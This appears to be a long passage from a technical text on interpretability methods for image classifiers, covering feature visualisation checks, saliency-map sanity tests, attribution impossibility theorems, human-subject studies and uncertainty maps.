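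A low score in the first few layers would not matter much, since a picture of a cat can have unusual colours and edges and still show a cat. Low scores in the middle layers are more of a problem, because a picture that explains how the network recognises cats should match photographs in the layers that respond to complex patterns and parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would get a low score by repeating the comparison with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for most networks, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than the synthesised pictures resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. A modest shift in the data is therefore unlikely to explain the synthesised pictures'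 low scores. But both collections consist of photographs, so the control does not show what score a recognisable drawing of a cat would get. If drawings also scored near 0, the low scores would be less specific to synthesised pictures.

### What the low scores rule out

The result is strong evidence that a class picture does not show how GoogLeNet processes photographs of that class. The picture still shows something that excites the class unit. The result does not weaken the case for the curve detectors, because the test covered only pictures for class units at the end of the network, and the evidence for the curve detectors includes drawings, photographs and hand-set weights.

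The score also has two weaknesses as a measure of shared processing. First, it weights every activation in a layer equally, although a class may depend on only a small part of the network. If a cat photograph and a cat picture both excited the few units that matter most but differed everywhere else, the score would be low. Second, it can be unstable where the two baselines are close. With baselines of 0.40 and 0.42, a change of 0.01 in the picture's correlation moves the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve, so the long stretch near 0 is more trustworthy than the value at any one layer.

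A high score also would not establish what a unit detects, so they call the comparison a sanity check. They give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its picture shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The picture would pass the check, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its pictures almost at will, with little change in its behaviour on photographs.

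### What the extremes of a function reveal

Geirhos and colleagues proved that even a perfect search would guarantee very little. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image x into an activation f(x). An ideal search would find the image x_max with the highest activation, the image x_min with the lowest, and the two activations themselves, f_max and f_min. They ask how well someone who knows only these four things can predict f(x) for a new image.

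One safe strategy is to guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every image, which keeps the error to at most half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem is that no strategy can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another unit with the same maximum and minimum for which the strategy's error is at least that large.

Two simple functions are enough to show why. Suppose an image is a single pixel with a brightness x between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and consider two units:

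A(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

B(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

| Brightness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have an activation of 0 for black and 1 for white, so the same two pictures describe both. For mid-grey, A gives 0 and B gives 1. A guess of 0.5 is off by 0.5 whichever unit it is, and any other guess is further off for one of them. It is not even possible to say whether mid-grey is closer to the maximum or the minimum, which is the second theorem. (A has the same minimum for all the darker shades, but giving the flat parts a slight slope would make the extremes unique and change little else.)

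Averaged over all shades, the two activations differ by 0.5, so the disagreement isn't confined to a single shade. Both functions are simple, since each needs only one ReLU.

Knowing more about the function does not always help much. A and B are both made of straight pieces and never decrease, so neither fact would distinguish them. For convex functions, whose graphs never rise above a straight line between two of their points, the guaranteed error is still at least a quarter of the range. A known limit on the slope helps only if it is strict enough. A and B have slopes of up to 2, so a limit of 2 would not rule out either. If the slope were known never to exceed 1, the function would have to be a straight line from 0 to 1, and every activation would be known.

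Even straight-line functions become ambiguous with two pixels. Adapting an example from the proofs, let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of each pixel and take the units

C = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)

D = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

C and D both give a maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and a minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. If both pixels are white, C gives 0.9 and D gives 0.1. The best picture has the right value for each pixel but does not show which pixel matters more. The picture of a cow in a meadow has the same weakness.

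### How much a worst case says about trained networks

The theorems show that predictions based on the pictures are not guaranteed to be right, but they do not show that such predictions are usually wrong. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training tends to produce units like A and B or units whose behaviour people can guess from the extremes. They argue that their counterexamples are at least simple enough for a network to learn.

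The theorem formally covers trained networks, but only weakly, because the proof starts with a function and constructs training data for which that function is the best answer. The images in that data are drawn uniformly from all possible images, nearly all of which look like noise. The theorem therefore doesn't establish anything specific about a network trained on ImageNet photographs.

In practice, researchers also have more evidence than two images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made several varied pictures for one unit, and Cammarata and colleagues read the weights of the curve detectors. More pictures of the same sort would not restore the guarantee, since two functions can share their ten highest peaks and still behave differently nearby. Weights are a different kind of evidence because they determine the function everywhere. However, the theorems assume that the search finds the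 true extremes, while a real search with regularisers only approximates them.

Geirhos and colleagues tested one prediction of their theory on 84 GoogLeNet units. If simpler functions are easier to understand from their extremes, people should make better predictions about units that behave more like straight-line functions. To measure straightness, they started the search from photographs that already activated a unit and recorded how much the gradient turned between steps. Less turning at the start went with better human predictions (correlation −0.36). That accounts for only about 13% of the variance in the rankings, and the relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps. A second measure of straightness had almost no correlation with human performance. They call the evidence preliminary, and it looks too dependent on the choice of measure to support much.

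### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

Experiments with people give a better idea of how useful the pictures are for an ordinary trained network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants images that excited a GoogLeNet channel strongly and others that excited it very little. These examples were either synthesised pictures or photographs from ImageNet. Participants then had to choose which of two new photographs would also excite the channel. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and participants who saw no examples did hardly better.

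| Examples shown | Participants | Correct with synthesised pictures | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | 23 | 65% | 73% |

The synthesised pictures clearly helped participants, but photographs, which Borowski and colleagues included only as a simple baseline, helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than others. Participants did only slightly better on units that researchers had picked for their clear pictures than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hand-picking therefore does not seem to explain why published pictures look informative.

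The accuracies are close to a best case, because one of the two new photographs was among those that activated the channel most and the other among those that activated it least, and participants got feedback after every answer. The comparison may also favour photographs over synthesised pictures as examples, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the pictures are meant to explain how units respond to natural images. That is a good answer if the goal is to understand how GoogLeNet classifies photographs, but synthesised pictures might still be better for predicting responses to unusual images.

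An accuracy of 82% is consistent with the theorems, which rule out only a method that works for every possible unit. People's guesses can still be right for many of the units in a particular network, but the theorems give no way to tell in advance which units people will misjudge.

Supporters of synthesised pictures also argue that they show what causes a unit to activate more clearly than photographs do. If nine photographs that excite a unit all show dogs on lawns, a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the dog or the lawn. A search that changes pixels should keep only what raises the activation. Zimmermann (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by asking people how covering a patch of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. Accuracy was 68% with synthesised pictures and 60% with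 no examples. Simpler alternatives, including photographs, worked about as well as the synthesised pictures.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used a similar task on nine models and found that larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to interpret. The newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) notes that this study covered only about 80 of the thousands of units in each model. It also cites later work that replaced human judgements with an automatic measure of how similar images look. That work found that the differences between models came mainly from a minority of very confusing units, which the researchers linked to superposition. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* therefore compares models by the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single units. For GoogLeNet,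 too, some of the errors in the human studies may come from units with several meanings, which no single picture could describe well.

Several researchers worked on both the human studies and the path check, so independent replications would be valuable. A paper that proposes a different way to make pictures includes an independent replication of the path check.

### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend synthesised pictures for exploratory work, in which a researcher looks for ideas about what a unit might do, but advise against them for confirmatory work, in which the researcher wants to establish that an idea is right. Carter and colleagues worked this way with the whale and the baseball, taking the idea from a synthesised picture and testing it on altered photographs. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* similarly requires an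 explanation to make sense to people, be testable in controlled experiments and allow precise changes to the model's behaviour.

This answers many of the objections, because a misleading picture then leads to a failed experiment instead of a false conclusion. It doesn't help with ideas that the pictures never suggest. A researcher who sees only the cow in the meadow may not think to test grass on its own.

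The other common advice is to show photographs next to the synthesised pictures, as Olah and colleagues recommended. Photographs pass the path check by definition, and the human studies suggest that they are more informative. But they are only a partial remedy. The theorems also apply to the photographs that activate a unit most, since these are extremes too, and other researchers have found ways to manipulate which photographs rank highest. Including photographs that activate the unit weakly or moderately would fill part of the gap. In the one-pixel example, a single grey image is enough to tell A from B.

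### Pictures that stay closer to photographs

Geirhos and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new way of making pictures to run the path check on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so for a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise. If x₀ is the photograph and h(x) stands for the activations of an early or middle layer, the search looks for the image x that maximises

f(x) − λ |h(x) − h(x₀)|

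The first term strengthens whatever in the image activates the unit, and the second keeps the image's activations at the chosen layer close to the photograph's. Together they can turn a photograph of an iguana into a more typical example of any class that the network partly recognises in it.

On GoogLeNet, conventional pictures again did badly on the check. The accentuated photographs did as well as real ones or better. Their activations resembled those of photographs in the class more than those photographs' activations resembled each other. With λ set to zero, this advantage over conventional pictures largely disappeared. With a very large λ, the score was excellent in early layers but fell in later ones.

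Some of this success comes from the method's setup, because the image starts as a photograph and the penalty keeps its activations close to those of a photograph. The method can also add details that were not in the photograph. When the researchers strengthened "school bus" in the iguana photograph, details of a bus appeared, although the iguana had lowered that class's score. They therefore cover the parts of the image that a heat map marks as unimportant, so the result also depends on the heat map.

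In a small test, people saw a photograph that excited a unit for an untypical reason, then chose which of two similar photographs would also excite it. They were right 50.3% of the time without help, 55.9% with the photographs that most excited the unit, and 58.4% with the accentuated image. *Feature Accentuation* reports a significant advantage for its images, but each average has a standard error of about 5 points, so a lead of 2.5 points over photographs is weak evidence. Passing the path check evidently did not make the units easy to predict.

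*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in several layers follow the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of maximising the activation. For each channel, it sorts the activations of the synthesised image and of the reference photographs, and pairs them by rank. If a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions, and the reference values are 2, 8 and 4, the targets are 8, 2 and 4. The loss is the average squared difference, here (9 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 3.7. A pattern that repeats all over the image produces too many high activations, which raises the loss. For units inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, to keep out backgrounds such as grass.

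The improvement is large by some measures. A ResNet-50 assigned 21% of the pictures made by the standard method to the class they were meant to show, compared with 99.9% of those from *VITAL*. CLIP, which was not used to make them, recognised 7% of the standard pictures and 67% of the *VITAL* ones, close to its 69% for real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also described the *VITAL* pictures more accurately in their own words.

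These tests mostly measure whether a picture is recognisable, whereas Borowski and colleagues had people predict activations. In one task, people judged how well a unit's picture matched image patches that strongly excite the unit. Görgün and colleagues use the same kind of patch as references, so their method had an advantage. The path check compares a picture's activations with those of photographs, so a method that copies the activations of photographs should also tend to score well on it. A good score is not certain, because the method ignores where in the image the activations occur. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses a related score, the distance between a picture and photographs of its class in the intermediate layers, and warns that no single measure is enough.

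The newest proposal addresses the limits of extremes more directly. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a unit or feature is best described by how it would change the mix of natural images. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image and s(x) the activation it produces, they draw images with the probability

q(x) = p(x) e^(βs(x)) / Z

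where β sets how strongly the activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only three kinds of image, and β is 1:

| Kind of image | Activation | Natural share | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 90% | 67% |
| Faint match | 1 | 9% | 18% |
| Strong match | 3 | 1% | 15% |

Maximising the activation would show only the strong matches. The weighted mix also includes faint ones, in proportions that depend on their activations. In principle, this removes the ambiguity in the theorems, because anyone who knew the exact proportions before and after weighting could work out every activation up to a constant. But a viewer sees only a handful of samples, and could not recover a unit's response to a particular photograph from them.

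Zhou and colleagues tested the approach on features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and generated the samples with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The diffusion model keeps the images realistic, but as with other learned priors, some details may come from it rather than from the DINOv3 features.

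## Heat maps on trained and randomised networks

Like feature visualisation, many heat maps start from the gradient with respect to the pixels, but a heat map leaves the photograph unchanged.

### Maps from the gradient

If S(x) is the logit of a chosen class for an image x, the gradient saliency map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

This gives one number per pixel. Researchers often display only the size of the number and ignore its sign.

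Take an image of three pixels and the logit

S = 3 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₂ − x₃)

If the pixels are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, the differences are 0.5 and −0.2. The ReLU sets the negative one to zero, so the logit is 1.5 and the gradient is (3, −3, 0). The map highlights the first two pixels equally and leaves the third dark. Yet lowering the third pixel from 0.6 to 0.3 would raise the logit by 0.2. The gradient doesn't show this because it measures only the effect of very small changes.

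Several popular methods are variations on this map:

| Method | Calculation | Map in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂x | 3, −3, 0 |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | 2.7, −1.2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient along the way from a black image to the photograph, then multiplies by the pixel's value | 2.7, −1.2, 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the maps of several noisy copies | About 3, −3, 0 with weak noise |
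| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the way back | 3, −3, 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures, but it can omit real effects. If the first weight in the example were −3 instead of 3, the true gradient would be (−3, 3, 0), but the guided map would be blank.

### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

Grad-CAM scores the positions of a convolutional layer, usually the last one, instead of single pixels. If Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of channel k at position (i, j) and Z is the number of positions, the channel's weight is its average gradient:

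αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The map is then ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). Suppose the last layer has two 2-by-2 channels, and the logit is twice the average of channel 1 minus the average of channel 2. The gradient of the logit is 2/4, or 0.5, for every activation in channel 1 and −0.25 for every activation in channel 2.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
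| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 |

The weighted sums add up to 1.5, which is the logit. In a network that ends like ResNet-18, the values in the map therefore add up to the logit, apart from a constant, before the final ReLU removes the evidence against the class.

ResNet-18's last maps have 7 by 7 positions, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels when software stretches the map over the photograph. After the second block, Grad-CAM would give a finer map of 56 by 56, but the channels there respond to simpler patterns, and averaging their gradients can lose information. In the last layer, all positions in a channel have the same gradient, so averaging loses nothing. In an earlier layer, an edge may raise the "cat" logit near the ears and lower it in the background. If the gradient is 1 at half the positions and −1 at the other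 half, the average is zero, and the channel contributes nothing to the map even though the logit depends on it at every position.

At any layer, the map shows little about the steps of the computation. The top left cell above would also score 1.75 if channel 1 had an activation of 3.5 and channel 2 had none, so the map does not show whether the evidence there was mixed or entirely for the class. A row of Grad-CAM maps from successive layers has the same limitation, even though it may look like a train of thought.

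Heat maps are also a poor guide to confidence, because software usually rescales each one to the full range of colours. Doubling all the logits raises confidence but leaves the rescaled map unchanged. Researchers who want to see uncertainty make separate heat maps of it.

### Replacing the weights and shuffling the labels

A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. For the main one, they used Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet:

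1. Compute the map for a photograph on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue block by block towards the input, until all the weights are random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They also randomised one layer at a time, keeping the others intact, and got similar results. They measured how similar the heat maps were using the correlation between pixel rankings, with and without the signs of the scores, SSIM, which compares local image structure, and a comparison of edge directions.

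In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST after shuffling all the training labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' heat maps with those of networks trained on the real labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
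|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more fragmented |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained | Signs changed, but the digit remained visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still highlighted most of the digit |

With integrated gradients, a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks. By then, the ranking of pixels by signed value had almost no correlation with the original, but the ranking by absolute value was still similar. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation fails. But by SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

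### Why an untrained network can draw a bird

Gradient × input gives zero for every black pixel, whatever the gradient is. A white digit on a black background therefore appears in the map even if the gradient is random.

The plain gradient can also trace outlines without training. Suppose an untrained filter covers two neighbouring pixels with weights of −0.7 and 1.1, and the network's output is the sum of the filter's responses after a ReLU. In a row of pixels that continues at the same brightness on both sides, the gradient is:

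| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The filter's response is 0 in the dark area, 1.1 across the edge and 0.4 in the bright area. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights that connect it to responses above zero. Each bright pixel has two such connections, so its gradient is 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4. Pixel 3 has only the connection with a weight of −0.7, so its gradient is −0.7. The map is therefore flat on both sides of the edge and has a different value at the edge. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for three-by-three filters and suspect that it also occurs in networks with many layers.

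They also ran an ordinary edge detector, a fixed formula that involves no network. Its pictures closely resembled some of the heat maps, especially those of guided backpropagation. A viewer who knows that the network answered "bird" and sees the outline of a bird may easily take it as confirmation.

### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. A digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network may highlight it too. The two maps would then be similar even if the method were sensitive to the weights.

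Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In one, they paired a photograph from one of five classes, such as espresso, with a photograph from one of five others, such as baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from the first group. With guided backpropagation, the maps of an untrained network highlighted both photographs, while those of the trained network highlighted only the espresso. The plain gradient gave the same result. Their evidence is example pictures, not measurements. The examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but not that it does so reliably on ordinary photographs.

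Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measures and to the way the test randomises the network. For two patches A and B of the maps, one factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, identical patches give 1. Unrelated noise, with a covariance of zero, gives 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that produces pure noise would therefore get an excellent score, and gradients in deep networks do resemble noise.

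Randomising the last layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers ignore a patch of plain lake surface, no later layer can respond to it, so a correct map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one activation is five times as large as another and both get random weights. If the stronger one contributes positively, the chance that the weaker one contributes more is only about 6%. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late convolution left the logits strongly correlated with the original ones because residual connections carried much of the signal, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

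Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by replacing the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although the randomisation test had ranked it below them. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the layers, also did much better than those two methods. Some of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, and they acknowledge that blurred patches make unnatural images. Still, they sensibly recommend using the randomisation test to check whether the weights have any effect on a map, but not to rank the methods that pass.

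Recent papers still use the test, usually with more caution. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports two similarity measures and warns that scores can stay high because image structure survives the randomisation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as one of several diagnostics. When the researchers randomised the last three layers of a VGG-16, the maps from their SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. This is a poor result even for a yes-or-no test, because those layers evidently had almost no influence on the map.

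*FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop-disease network on 40 apple images. After the researchers randomised the network's final classifier, the correlation with the original maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation rose to 0.81 when they randomised one more block, and fell below 0.35 only when they randomised earlier blocks too. SmoothGrad's maps had changed substantially in Adebayo and colleagues' label test, so the difference supports Yona and Greenfeld's point that testing a method on one task is not enough to establish whether it is sound.

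### What some attributions cannot reveal

People often use a heat map to answer a "what if" question, such as whether the prediction would change if a watermark were fainter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some methods cannot answer such questions reliably. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete, which means that the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is also linear, which means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, each pixel's score depends only on its own function.
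- The type of network can represent a wide enough range of functions made of straight pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the question is about.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, are both complete and linear. One pixel is enough to see the problem. Suppose the baseline is black, the pixel's brightness in the photograph is 0.6, and each network's output follows straight lines between the values shown, with the last line continuing beyond 0.6:

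| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.3 | Output at 0.6 | Score | Effect of brightening the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |

A, B and C have the same score but behave differently, and D has a score of zero although its output is sensitive to the pixel. More generally, under the theorem's three conditions, no rule based only on such scores can guarantee better results than random guessing.

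The theorem does not cover linear models, which these methods describe correctly, or the plain gradient, which answers the question for small enough changes. It also does not cover Grad-CAM, whose scores need not add up to the required difference. Like the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues about synthesised pictures, it concerns the worst case, so trained networks could still be easier to predict.

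Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores indicated the direction or the size of the effect. SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the image) were all close to random guessing. This is strong evidence against interpreting individual pixels, but weaker evidence against using heat maps to look for regions, as people normally do. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiment did not test them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for some very simple functions, and that scores for groups of features can succeed.

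The reliable alternative is to change the image and run the network again. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of brightness, and we want to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one pixel can shift the output by more than 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives five random trials a probability of at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of detecting such a shift, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of pixels. For ten pixels changed together, such as a small watermark, they estimate about 20,000 runs. Searching for the regions whose removal changes the prediction most, as Fong does in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), takes less computation, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out that such methods still lack guarantees.

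### Catching a planted cue

Heat maps can still expose a bad classifier. In Birchfield's experiment with the white square in the corner of every car photograph, the network's accuracy depended heavily on the square. Birchfield also checked how often the highest point of each heat map fell inside the five-by-five-pixel square where the marker had been:

| Network | Test images | Gradient saliency | Grad-CAM |
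|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | With the square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Without the square | 56% | 92% |

The first row is a control. Both networks received the same conspicuous square, but the maps highlighted it only for the network that had learned to use it. An edge detector would have given the same map for both.

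Birchfield takes the 92% in the last row as a sign that Grad-CAM is the better detector, because it reveals the network's reliance on the corner even when the square is missing. But a map that highlights an empty corner is a questionable explanation of that particular prediction. According to Birchfield's preface, an AI model wrote the book, so the figures are worth checking with the accompanying code.

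Birchfield knew where the square was and could measure whether the maps highlighted it. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut would have to notice an odd pattern and then recognise it as a problem. A shortcut that overlaps the object, such as its colour, would be much harder to find this way, because the map would highlight the object as expected.

### Better controls

Newer evaluations compare heat maps with stronger baselines than a random map. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which concerns classifiers that recognise AI-generated images, argues that a heat map should beat the best trivial alternative. One such alternative is a map that always highlights the centre, which can score well without any information about the network because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. The paper also warns that deleting a region creates an unnatural image, and recommends filling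 the region with pixels from a matching original where one exists.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) applies several controls to mammograms. One is a map made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the image from a slightly blurred one, which leaves small bright spots. If a heat map's performance drops on dense breasts by no more than this simple map's does, the difficulty may lie in the images. Another control fills the lesion with surrounding tissue, measures the fall in the classifier's score, and subtracts the average fall from filling regions of the same shape elsewhere. If filling the lesion lowers the score by 0.5 and filling other regions lowers it by 0.1, the difference of 0.4 shows that the classifier relies on the lesion. Without this check, a researcher might blame the heat map for missing a lesion that the classifier never used.

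Passing randomisation tests remains a useful minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests of Adebayo and colleagues necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for a practical task.

### Whether heat maps help people

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people to predict whether a VGG-16 classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, including successes, misses and false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP heat maps of these examples.

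People who saw heat maps correctly predicted the network's answers 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of 14. The maps helped people notice some of the features the network was sensitive to, but knowing these features did little to help them predict its answers to new photographs.

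Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of people using heat maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without heat maps, 55% found a benefit in at least some conditions, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. A study could report more than one outcome. The heat map method made little difference. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the review set no minimum quality standard and only about half of the studies reported statistical analyses.

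The evidence is somewhat more encouraging for predicting errors. Heat maps helped people judge the AI, for example by predicting its answer, usually only when the AI was wrong, and helped people classify the image themselves usually only when it was right. A heat map may therefore help someone who is looking for mistakes, but do little for someone who wants a correct diagnosis when the AI is wrong. Some of the studies found that heat maps made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

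*Sparks of Explainability* describes a study in which 1,150 participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Some had heat maps to help them, some had no maps, and some, as a control, had maps that marked conspicuous parts of the image without using the classifier. This last group did worse than the people who had no maps.

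## Picturing where a prediction's uncertainty comes from

In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) add two maps that show which parts of a photograph left the network unsure, information that a class heat map lacks. One shows missing evidence, which they call vacuity, and the other shows conflicting evidence, which they call dissonance.

### Missing and conflicting evidence

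Their networks have no softmax. The last layer gives each class an amount of evidence, which can be zero but not negative. If there are K classes, eₖ is the evidence for class k, and S is all the evidence plus K, then

belief in class k = eₖ / S

vacuity = K / S

probability of class k = (eₖ + 1) / S

The beliefs and the vacuity always add up to one. With two classes, cat and dog, the same even split can arise in very different ways:

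| Evidence for cat and dog | Belief in each | Vacuity | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 and 9 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Confidence is 0.5 in both rows, but vacuity distinguishes an image that gives the network no evidence for either animal from one that looks like both. Dissonance is high when the beliefs are large and similar. If only two classes have any belief, dissonance is twice the smaller belief, so it is 0 in the first row and 0.9 in the second. A trained network produces these numbers, so an unfamiliar image may still yield a lot of evidence.

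To turn the numbers into maps, Jeong and colleagues make a heat map for every class with FullGrad, a gradient method that also counts the constants added in each layer. For a unit that computes ReLU(2x + 1) with x = 3, the output is 7, and FullGrad attributes 6 to the input and 1 to the constant. They then rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. If Gₖ is the rescaled score for class k at some position, the vacuity there is

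1 − Σₖ (belief in class k) × Gₖ

Suppose the network assigns a belief of 0.95 to "cat" and 0 to every other class. Vacuity is then 0.05 where the cat map is brightest and 1 in the background, where the cat map is zero. The vacuity map is the cat map with its colours reversed. It marks the background as lacking evidence, although the network had strong evidence for its prediction. If software stretches the map to the full range of colours, a belief of 0.3 in "cat" and 0 in every other class produces the same picture.

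The dissonance map uses only classes with a belief above 0.1. For each pair of these classes, the method multiplies several factors at every position, which simplify to the smaller of the two classes' scores times their average belief. It then averages the results over all pairs. For example, beliefs of 0.35 and 0.37 and scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6 × 0.36, or about 0.22. If the second score were 0.1, the value would be about 0.04. The map therefore shows where the heat maps of two competing classes overlap. If fewer than two classes pass the threshold, the map is blank. This is usual for confident predictions, but it would also happen if ten classes had a belief of 0.09 each, which is a severe conflict.

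### What the maps show on real images

Jeong and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and ResNet-18s on SVHN, CIFAR-10, Imagenette (larger photographs from ten easy ImageNet classes) and brain scans covering four degrees of dementia. Accuracy was between 95% and 99%.

One uncertain image, a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat, has a belief of 0.37 in "dog" and 0.35 in "cat", a vacuity of 0.28 and a dissonance of 0.70. The dissonance map highlights the face and upper body, which is plausible because cats and dogs share many features there.

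Another example is less convincing. For an image of the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist, the network, which has no class for statues, assigns a belief of 0.47 to "parachute" and 0.33 to "church". The parachute map marks the parachutist and the church map marks the statue, with little overlap. Jeong and colleagues say the dissonance map locates the conflict in these two objects. But its formula gives a value near zero wherever only one class has a high score, so it is poorly suited to conflicts between separate objects. Any bright areas in the map may come from rescaling faint values.

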